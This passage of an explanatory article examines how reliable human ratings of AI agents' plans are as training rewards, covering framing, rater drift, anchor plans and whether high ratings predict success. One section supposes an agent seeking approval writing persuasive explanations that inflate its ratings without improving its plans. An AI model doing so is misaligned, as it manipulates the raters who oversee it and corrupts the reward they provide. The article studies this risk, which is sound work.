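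Neither familiarity with automated systems (correlation 0.056) nor experience with language models (0.053) helped people tell good plans from flawed ones. But He and colleagues did not measure familiarity with the tasks themselves, so someone who often exchanges currency might still have spotted the combined step.

### Middling cases and harder questions

Agreement can depend on which agent people are judging, even with the same instructions, as it did for the computer-use agents in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*.

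Some of this variation comes from how many cases are borderline. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Undergraduates' ratings of the plausibility of everyday events also varied most for the "somewhat implausible" ones. Plans probably follow the same pattern, since almost anyone can recognize a hopeless plan. This is another reason not to rely on an agreement figure from a mixture of excellent and terrible plans.

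Reliability also depends on what people are asked to judge. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students each labelled the same 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. They matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on both where the risk came from and what harm could result, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. They had the full record of each run, so they had trouble diagnosing failures rather than predicting them.

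A rater who does badly on one question may do well on another. In *iOSWorld* (2026), four people graded runs by a phone agent. The person who agreed least with an AI judge about whether tasks had succeeded (kappa 0.64) agreed most with it about individual rubric items (0.72). The four people graded different numbers of runs, and a rater can agree with an AI judge and still be wrong. But a developer who tests raters on only one question could drop the best rater for another.

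### Scoring one plan or comparing two

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which many researchers consider more reliable than single scores. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief on chat responses.

The study used 720 conversations from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, each with two possible responses. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality". In one format, they scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. Each annotator judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order, and each item had two annotators.

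| Agreement between two annotators | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the score, or for the direction and size of the preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa for which response is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same choice of response, or both neutral | 54% | 59% |
| Large disagreements (3 or 4 points) | 9.8% | 13% |

For the second and third rows, Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a preference from each annotator's two single scores. Neither format is clearly more reliable.

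However, the same person often gave different answers in the two formats. The preference implied by an annotator's scores matched that annotator's direct choice 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Two annotators making the same comparison agreed 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Switching formats therefore changed the answers almost as much as switching annotators.

Annotators also disputed mostly different items in each format. The overlap between the two sets of large disagreements was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would probably give between 0.1 and 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 for the pooled answers from both formats, barely above the 0.44 for the comparisons alone.

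Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure related but different things. That may be right, but nobody in the study answered in the same format twice. If annotators had repeated the comparisons and agreed with their own first answers at a kappa of 0.50, the format would have made no difference. The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because each item had only two annotators and some large disagreements would disappear if other people judged the item.

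The format may matter for plans because comparing two of them can reveal a problem that a rater missed when scoring each alone. Marta gave a 5 to both the flight plan and the plan that first asks the user to confirm the date. If she saw them side by side, the second plan would draw her attention to the date, and she might then notice that the meeting is next Wednesday. A comparison can also make a mediocre plan look better than it is, if the other plan is bad.

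*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found signs that the way a question is put affects the judgment. Annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, first one at a time and then in pairs. The two sets of scores disagreed about which response was better, or whether they were tied, in 58% of 500 comparisons. The scale was the same both times, so seeing the other response may have changed what annotators paid attention to. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports a rank correlation of about 0.45 between the results of scoring videos of computer-generated gestures and the results of comparing them.

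Comparisons did improve agreement in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts made comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. The experts used the scale very differently, with one giving the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid that problem, although the experts differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to about a quarter of the time. This study compared whole rankings, in which mistakes about single pairs can partly cancel out, so it doesn't contradict the chat results. The chat study is a closer match to an approval reward, which goes to one plan at a time.

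The order of the options is another part of the framing. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. This probably reflects better first responses rather than a bias towards whatever comes first, because the first responses also got more 5s when people scored them individually (23% against 16%).

### The same request in different words

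Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in training don't reflect a settled preference. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chat responses, they found 683 pairs in which one person had rated two very similar prompts. In 136 of those pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

That figure may be unreliable. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, and it is unclear why the two figures differ. Also, 70 of the 136 pairs are a poor test of consistency because the prompts were identical but the AI's responses were not, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

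They ran a cleaner test on the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected. They judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording.

| What both requests asked about | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
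| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the differences were larger than 30 points. The second and third rows have similar percentages but would affect training differently. For the app, some people found the first wording more harmful and others the second, so the average barely moved. With enough raters, that kind of inconsistency mostly cancels out. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding raters would not remove the drop. With plans, a shift like this would be part of the plan-by-framing variance, which limits reliability when every rater sees the same wording.

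The test has weaknesses. One researcher decided which requests meant the same thing, and the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since one is for a rapid rise in reactivity and the other is for maximum power. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so some of the 16.7% is ordinary noise. Nearly everyone scored the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for 30-point disagreements.

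### Did removing inconsistent raters flip 18.6% of labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the 150 requests. Their appendix appears to support a lower figure of 11.3%, since it lists 17 reversals when only the consistent raters count. The published figure seems to add the 11 reversals listed when only the inconsistent raters count, which would bring the total to 28, or 18.7%.

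They also report that removing the less consistent half of the raters shifted the average rating by 13.2 points. But that figure is the difference between the two halves' averages, so the removal would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

The raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues removed also may not have been worse. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme and across random sets of requests. But requests on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous. Someone who gave a harm score of 95 to everything that mentioned self-harm, including a question about prevention, would count as consistent, while someone who told the requests apart might not. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores. The reversals show that majority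 verdicts depend on who is in the panel, but not which panel was right.

### Three ways a rating can fail

Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable answers into categories that need different remedies. The categories describe preferences about chat responses and harm, but they also apply to judgments of plans.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Suppose Marta, who knows nothing about databases, has to rate a plan for moving a hospital's records to a new database. She gives it a 4 because the form requires a score. The developer should discard such answers, or let raters say they can't judge the plan.

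A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. If the form shows the flight plan's price in large type, Marta thinks about cost and rates the plan 5, but if the form shows a calendar, she thinks about the meeting and rates the plan 2. Both ratings contain some information because price and date both matter, so asking about each separately would help more than discarding her ratings.

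A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process. In PRISM, one chatbot repeated the user's message, and the same rater scored this reply 47 once and 1 another time, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time. With plans, a rater might think 1 is the best score, or a small screen might cut off the last step. The remedy is to fix the form or the instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these categories to 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artifacts. The last case seemed to be a real opinion that the rater had not fully settled. These counts don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent answers. The classification also depended partly on interpretation. For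 instance, they classified every greeting in the sample as a non-attitude because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

These checks would miss the original disagreement between Marta and Owen, who understand "makes sense" differently. Each could give the same score every time, however the question was worded, while the two of them were answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance and recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

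### When the agent explains its plan

An agent's explanation is also part of the framing, and because the agent writes it, training can shape it. Some explanations contain new facts. Owen should raise his score if the agent adds that the user has confirmed the meeting is tomorrow, but he learns nothing about the plan if the agent adds only that this is clearly the most efficient itinerary.

Explanations distort how people rank plans when they raise the ratings of some plans more than others for reasons unrelated to quality. This happens, for example, if an agent argues more persuasively for expensive flights than for cheap ones.

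*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* tested explanations of plans directly. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. On average, they correctly accepted or rejected 1.52 of 2 plans without an explanation and 1.76 with one. Their trust in the planner didn't change significantly. However, the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and named the step that failed, so they gave people the answer rather than arguing for the plan, as an agent seeking approval might.

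Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). People who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with theirs.

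*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI's predictions, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or none. If the same happened with plan ratings, fewer raters would notice what the agent missed, as Owen did.

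Explanations don't always make a difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether they read an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation (5.70 to 5.78 on a seven-point scale). They also reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points. A confident tone might therefore raise plan ratings, but the AI may also have been more certain about easier questions, which could explain the difference.

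Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions, though they did not study ratings of plans.

### What a study has to vary

The simplest way to estimate the plan-by-framing variance is to compare two framings. Suppose the same *n* raters score every plan both with and without the agent's explanation. For each plan, the researchers subtract its average score without the explanation from its average with it. If *d* is this difference, its variance across plans is

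Var(d) = 2σ²_pf + 2σ²_prf / n

The first term comes from the plan-by-framing variance and the second from the residual, which acts as noise here. An explanation that raised every score equally would add the same amount to each *d*, so it would not affect the variance.

With the variances invented earlier, 0.10 for plan-by-framing and 0.30 for the residual, Var(d) is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 for ten raters. For one rater it would be 0.80, three-quarters of it noise. A G study estimates the noise and subtracts it, but the result is much more precise when there is less noise to subtract. The number of plans matters too. In the harm ratings, almost all the movement in averages came from the reactor pair, so three pairs are far too few to estimate a variance.

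Ghafouri and colleagues describe two ways to collect the data. Giving different versions to different raters costs almost nothing extra, but it would add 2σ²_pr / n to the variance in the formula, or 0.04 with ten raters. Having the same people rate both versions several days apart costs more but avoids the added variance. Either way, the versions have to mean the same thing, so the explanation can't add facts about the plan.

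Wording, explanation, order and format are separate parts of the framing, so researchers who changed them all at once couldn't tell which one mattered. Testing two versions of each in every combination would need 16 forms, but they could assign the forms at random instead of showing all 16 to everyone. Comparisons need an extra step because they don't produce a score for each plan, so Dsouza and Kovatchev turned pairs of scores into preferences.

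The plans should come from several kinds of task, and many should be of middling quality, since wording seems to matter more when people are unsure. Six task types with ten plans each, two framings and ten raters would take 1,200 ratings. Some raters should also score a few plans twice with the same wording, to separate the effect of framing from the ordinary variation in their ratings. If the two ratings are several days apart, though, the raters' standards may also shift.

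## Do raters' standards change over time?

Suppose Marta rates the flight plan again two months later and gives it a 3 instead of a 5. Several kinds of change could explain the lower rating, and some take much longer than others.

| Change | How long it takes | How it could lower Marta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hours | The flight plan is her eightieth that day, and she is tired and impatient |
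| Contrast | Minutes | The plan just before it was excellent |
| Drift in severity | Weeks or months | She has gradually become stricter about every plan |
| Revised criteria | Whenever a new case teaches her something | She has seen an agent book the wrong day and now checks dates |

In a G study that repeats the ratings on several dates, these changes affect different variance components. If all the raters become stricter, the occasion component grows. If Marta becomes stricter while Owen becomes more lenient, the rater-by-occasion interaction grows. New criteria lower the scores of some plans but not others, which increases the plan-by-occasion interaction. They can therefore change the ranking even when every rater adopts them. Contrast mostly adds to the residual if each rater sees the plans in a different random order. Fatigue can look like any of these changes unless the study also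 records how long each rater had been working.

No published study appears to have tracked how raters' standards for AI plans change over time. Most of the evidence comes from exams, because researchers have studied examiners for decades.

### Changes within a session

In a common type of medical exam, students move between stations and an examiner at each station scores them. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, describe two earlier studies with opposite results. In one, scores rose by 0.88% per station, so students scored 8.8% higher at a station if they reached it at the end of the exam. In the other, scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students. Neither result shows whether the examiners' standards or the students' performance had changed.

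Yeates and colleagues had examiners score videos in between live students. The same video came early in the session for some examiners and late for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when they came early and 18.6 when they came late, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter. Nearly a quarter of performances in the exam were close enough to a pass mark for a shift of that size to change the result.

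However, the researchers found no significant trend when they analysed the live and video scores together. The estimated slope was −0.06 points per performance, or a drop of about half a point between the early and late parts of a session. Yeates and colleagues think differences between live students hid the effect, but they call the result tentative, partly because examiners knew which performances were videos.

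The same study found no contrast effect. Videos scored slightly higher after strong performances than after weak ones (19.5 against 18.9), whereas contrast would have lowered their scores, and the difference was not significant. Earlier experiments with doctors who assessed trainees had found a contrast effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect explained 24% of the variance in scores, more than the 18% explained by assessors' general severity. In the later study, Yeates and colleagues relied on natural differences between students, which may have been too small to produce the effect. Quality could vary much more from one plan to the next in a batch that mixes plans from trained and untrained agents. If each rater sees the plans in a different random order, contrast mostly averages out, but if all raters see them in the same order, it raises or lowers the scores of the same plans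 every time.

### Changes over weeks, months and years

Over longer periods, examiners' average standards usually change only a little, while individuals move in different directions. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) reviews several studies. Congdon and McQueen followed ten raters for a week as they scored writing by 8,285 schoolchildren, and nine became stricter while one became more lenient. Pinot de Moira and colleagues found that 78 raters of an English exam became slightly stricter on average over several weeks. Myford and Wolfe gave 101 raters a series of 28 check essays. Only a small proportion drifted significantly, some in each direction, and the change usually appeared at a single check and then went away. In national tests in England, *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no common direction of change but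 large changes within individuals.

Drift can also bring raters closer together. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. The researchers also gave feedback on severity to team leaders, who passed it on to the raters, but they could not tell whether it helped because they believed it had influenced the control group too.

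Some drift is an improvement. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on English writing tests in England, compared markers with a panel of experts. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers began 0.4 marks too strict and new markers 0.9 marks too strict. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new markers half a mark more lenient. Most other changes were not significant. The markers knew they could lose their jobs over these checks, so their ordinary marking may have been less stable.

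Baird and colleagues used G theory to measure drift in the marking of a geography exam from 2009 to 2011, with more than 60,000 marked answers each year. They divided each marker's work into four successive periods. The computer system distributed answers at random, so answers in the last period should have been about as good as those in the first. The period explained almost none of the variance in any year, so the markers didn't shift together. The marker-by-period interaction was 2% of the total variance in 2009 and close to zero in the other two years.

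Even 2% can matter to a developer who wants to correct for severity. In 2009, the marker-by-period variance was 0.165 and the variance from markers' overall severity was 0.282, so a marker's severity in one period only roughly predicted their severity in the next. From one year to another, severity correlated moderately in geography and not significantly in psychology. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, which followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, also found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable.

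Corrections for a rater's severity go out of date when the rater's standards change. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested such corrections on four components of a clinical skills exam for US doctors. Corrections based on ratings from one point in time lost much of their value over the following months, and in some cases made scores worse. For example, if Owen is a point stricter than everyone else in January, the developer might add a point to all his scores. If he is no stricter than the others by April, that correction makes his scores a point too high.

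Drift in raters' standards may have little effect on a student's final test score. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. This finding may not apply to approval rewards, which don't combine many answers as a test score does.

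### Agreement doesn't reveal a shared shift

Suppose three raters all score the same three plans 5, 4 and 3 in January, then 4, 3 and 2 in March. The raters agree perfectly in both months, and their January and March scores correlate perfectly. But a developer who approves plans that score at least 4 would approve two in January and only one in March. Kappa, alpha and the ICC compare raters with one another, so they would not show the change.

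Correlating raters' scores with an official answer key doesn't reveal a uniform shift in their standards either. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, 315 practitioners learned to rate how well young people were functioning at home, at school and elsewhere. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the official scores at first, and 0.986 three years later among the 193 who were tested again. This is strong evidence that they still ranked cases correctly, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had become two points stricter.

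The standards of raters who train together may well shift in the same direction. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems*, measured how far the marks of 567 examiners in 110 teams were from those of the principal examiner. After allowing for the type of marking scheme, differences between teams explained 16% of the remaining variation in accuracy, while differences between individuals within a team explained 6%. The researchers concluded that supervisors had created their own marking cultures during training. Checking examiners only against their teammates would miss these differences between teams.

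### Are people who rate AI like examiners?

The examiners in that study were mostly practising teachers of the subject, and most had marked the exam before. They had a day of training in teams of about five, and then a supervisor checked ten of their marked papers. In the geography exam, the computer also included answers that the chief examiner had already marked, without identifying them.

People who rate AI often work under less settled conditions than examiners. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), many are crowd workers or contractors, and public reports describe low pay, insecure contracts, high volumes and little support. Most of those reports concern content moderation rather than preference ratings. Raters' instructions and the AI models they judge can also change partway through the job, whereas an examiner marks the same questions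 for the whole exam. This suggests that raters' standards could drift more than examiners', although nobody seems to have compared the two groups. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a worrying case in which agreement between annotators of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá texts visibly declined from batch to batch. The original researchers did not investigate why.

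Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could affect raters' preferences. They hypothesise that people under sustained psychological strain favour chat responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If 20% of comparisons came from raters under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose these responses, the overall preference for them would rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence yet that the effect exists.

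The paper describes how a company could test whether raters' preferences change with time worked, breaks or strain. Timestamps show how long a rater has been working and when they took breaks, and the share of distressing prompts they have recently seen gives a rough measure of strain. The company would have to control for the topic of the prompt, the version of the AI model and any change in the instructions. If preferences stayed stable after those controls, the hypothesis that they change with these factors would lose support.

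Outsiders usually lack such data, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose comparing how public models respond to distressing and neutral prompts. This is weaker evidence, because a company may have deliberately made its model sympathetic to people in distress. For plans, the company's own records would be more useful, since they could show, for instance, whether raters approve plans more readily near the end of a long shift.

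### Noise or a change of mind?

People often reverse their judgments within days, so a reversal doesn't always mean their standards have changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They kept slight preferences in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance.

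Some inconsistency may come from learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long annotation task. Agreement between a person's own two sets of labels averaged only 0.442 (alpha). The paper points out that perfect consistency would have ruled out any increase in competence. But if people had learned to apply the same criteria, they should have agreed more with one another afterwards. Agreement rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and didn't improve among non-experts (0.290 before and 0.286 after).

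One rater's labels can change over time in an orderly way. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the text in nearly the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels followed much the same sequence, shifted by one step, so the expert had not simply labelled at random.

The largest of these studies is about moral judgments. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how long they had waited and how much they drank. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the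 patients and their details in a new order each time.

When people made the same comparison repeatedly, on average 6% to 20% of a person's answers went against their own usual answer. Two answers by the same person would therefore differ roughly 10% to 30% of the time. People reversed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to predict their choices from the patients' details. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree slightly less (rank correlation −0.12). For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less and less accurately.

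People's values may have stayed the same while their answers were noisy. Keswani and colleagues argue against pure noise because people reversed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. But noise would produce that pattern too, since even someone with fixed values would often reverse a close decision.

The other possibility is that people really changed their minds. Better evidence for this is that session models differ more when the sessions are further apart. Ordinary noise should make models from neighbouring sessions disagree as much as models from sessions two weeks apart. But the correlation is weak, and boredom building up over several sessions could also produce it. The more consistent people relied on fewer of the patients' details as time went on, which could mean that they were getting tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them.

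If raters' answers change because of noise, a developer should average the old and new ones, but if they change because people have thought harder about the question, the new ones should count for more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. That would be easy to do with plans. If Marta says she lowered her score because the flights are on the wrong day, the developer knows she has added a criterion and can ask the other raters to check dates too.

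### Separating the raters from the plans

In the geography exam, random distribution kept the quality of the answers steady throughout the marking period, but an agent's plans are supposed to change during training. Rising scores may therefore reflect better plans or more lenient raters, while flat scores may mean that the agent has stopped improving or that the raters have raised their standards as they got used to better plans.

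A developer can tell these explanations apart by having raters rescore a fixed set of plans, called anchor plans, at intervals. The videos in the medical exam served the same purpose. Here is an invented example with 20 anchor plans.

| Average score | Week 1 | Week 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's new plans | 3.2 | 3.7 | +0.5 |
| Anchor plans | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The anchor plans are the same in both weeks, so the 0.4-point drop in their scores comes from the raters. If the raters have become stricter about all plans by the same amount, the agent has improved by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 points. If the anchors' scores had instead risen by 0.5, the raters' leniency would explain the agent's whole increase. If the anchors' scores had risen by 0.8, the agent's plans would have become 0.3 points worse even though their scores rose.

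The estimate is only reliable with enough ratings. Suppose the change in one rater's score for one anchor has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the changes are independent. With five raters and 20 anchors, the standard error of the average change is 1/√100 = 0.1, so a fall of 0.4 is clearly more than chance. With two raters and three anchors, the standard error is 0.41, and the same fall could easily be chance.

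In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled contrasting phrases in research papers. One of them marked 5.6% of phrases from recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. Each annotator also labelled 80 hidden repeats, but only two of this annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few changes to show whether the annotator's standard had moved.

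The developer should also calculate the change for each rater. If Marta's anchor scores fall by 0.8 and Owen's stay the same, the average fall is 0.4, but only Marta's scores need correcting. Raters shouldn't know which plans are anchors, and mixing the anchors with new plans makes them harder to recognize.

Choosing anchors by their earlier scores can bias estimates of drift, a problem Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) analyse in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Suppose the developer picks plans that one rater scored 5. Some of those scores were too high by chance, so a second rater in the same week gives the plans an average of only 4.4. If raters give them an average of 4.3 in week 9, standards have moved by 0.1, but a simple comparison with the original scores suggests a fall of 0.7. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the later scores with second scores from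 the original period, separately for each original score. In simulations, this method detected drift well, while the simple comparison could be seriously biased. They note that the same issue arises when a new version of an automated scorer replaces an old one.

Revised criteria are harder to correct for because they don't affect all plans equally. Suppose eight of the 20 anchors don't address a problem with the date, like the original flight plan, and their scores fall by a full point while the other 12 don't change. The average still falls by 0.4, but only because the raters have started checking dates. Suppose also that 40% of the agent's week-1 plans had the same fault and that none of its week-9 plans do. The agent's average rose from 3.2 to 3.7 by the old criteria, but the week-1 plans would have averaged 2.8 by the new ones, which makes the improvement 0.9 instead of 0.5. To decide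 which criteria to use, the developer would have to carry out some of the anchor plans and see how often the date problem ruins the trip.

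## Do the plans that people rate highly turn out to work?

The most direct way to check a rating is to carry out the plan. If Marta's scores are informative, plans she rates 5 should reach their goals more often than plans she rates 2. Random error limits how strong that relationship can be, and mistakes that raters share can weaken or reverse it.

### How well could a noisy rating predict success?

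Split each rating X into the plan's universe score T, which is its average over all acceptable raters and framings, and an error E. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome Y, they spread the ratings out without telling anyone more about the outcome. The correlation between rating and outcome is then

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Since corr(T, Y) can't exceed 1, the rating's correlation with success can't exceed the square root of its reliability. In the invented example from the section on variance, a rating from one person using one wording has a reliability of 0.33, so its correlation with success can be at most 0.58.

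If ratings and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the higher-rated of two plans turns out better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Rating | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with success | Best chance of picking the better of two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on the feasibility of a research proposal | 0.10 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Average of a little over two such reviewers | 0.22 | 0.47 | 66% |
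| One rater, one wording (invented variances) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Five raters, one wording (invented variances) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Ten raters split between two wordings (invented variances) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 83% |

The limits are uncertain because they depend on estimated reliabilities. Yu and colleagues give a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.47 for the reliability of 0.22 in the second row, so the highest possible correlation could be anywhere from zero to 0.69.

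Outcomes can be noisy too, since good plans sometimes fail and people disagree when they score results. The limit on the correlation between ratings and outcomes is then the square root of the ratings' reliability multiplied by the outcomes' reliability.

### Mistakes that raters share

The formula sets no lower limit on corr(T, Y). The three raters who forgot the time difference between London and Amsterdam had perfect reliability, but their scores did not correlate with success.

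In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts predict results. They took 45 pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority picked the better method in 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss, yet individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time.

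The 75.1% agreement with the majority is weak evidence that the experts shared the same mistakes, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% implies that two experts agreed on only about 55% to 63% of pairs, so most of their errors could be noise. With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 63%.

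There is better evidence of a shared mistake in a set of pairs that Wen and colleagues picked because the more mathematically complex method had lost. Experts often chose the complex method anyway. A leaning towards complex methods would have helped on pairs where the complex method had won, so this test doesn't show how much the leaning lowers experts' accuracy overall.

The descriptions did contain useful clues. The researchers trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected it to a search tool for older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs and 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs.

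AI judges can also share a bias. *HindSight* (2026) scored 200 AI-written research ideas by whether they matched influential papers that appeared later. AI judges overrated ideas that sounded novel and underrated ideas that anticipated real research.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The largest test of ratings against results is a follow-up to the study of research proposals by people and AI. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a random proposal from topics the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers didn't know which kind they had, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181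 reviews of the finished projects.

Reviewers scored four criteria in both rounds, each on a scale from 1 to 10. For effectiveness, they had to predict in the first round whether the method would work well, but could read the results in the second.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
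| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas' lead in the second round is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the lead is significant for every score in the table except novelty, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

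If a developer had used the first-round scores as approval, training would have pushed the agent towards proposals like the AI ones, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse.

Si and colleagues also calculated how well an idea's score before the experiments predicted its score afterwards.

| Correlation between the two rounds | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
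| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

These correlations are close to what noise alone would produce, but they don't prove that the reviewers had poor judgment. The earlier estimate of 0.08 for the reliability of a single review implies a reliability of about 0.17 for the average first-round effectiveness score. If the second-round average had a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation would be only √(0.17 × 0.6), or about 0.32, even if the reviewers' judgment were perfect apart from noise. With so few ideas, the observed correlations of 0.02 and 0.17 are compatible with both 0.32 and zero.

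The comparison between human and AI ideas is more informative, because averaging over 19 or 24 ideas removes much of the noise. The averages suggest that the reviewers' forecasts were too favourable to the AI ideas in particular.

### Could something else explain the drop?

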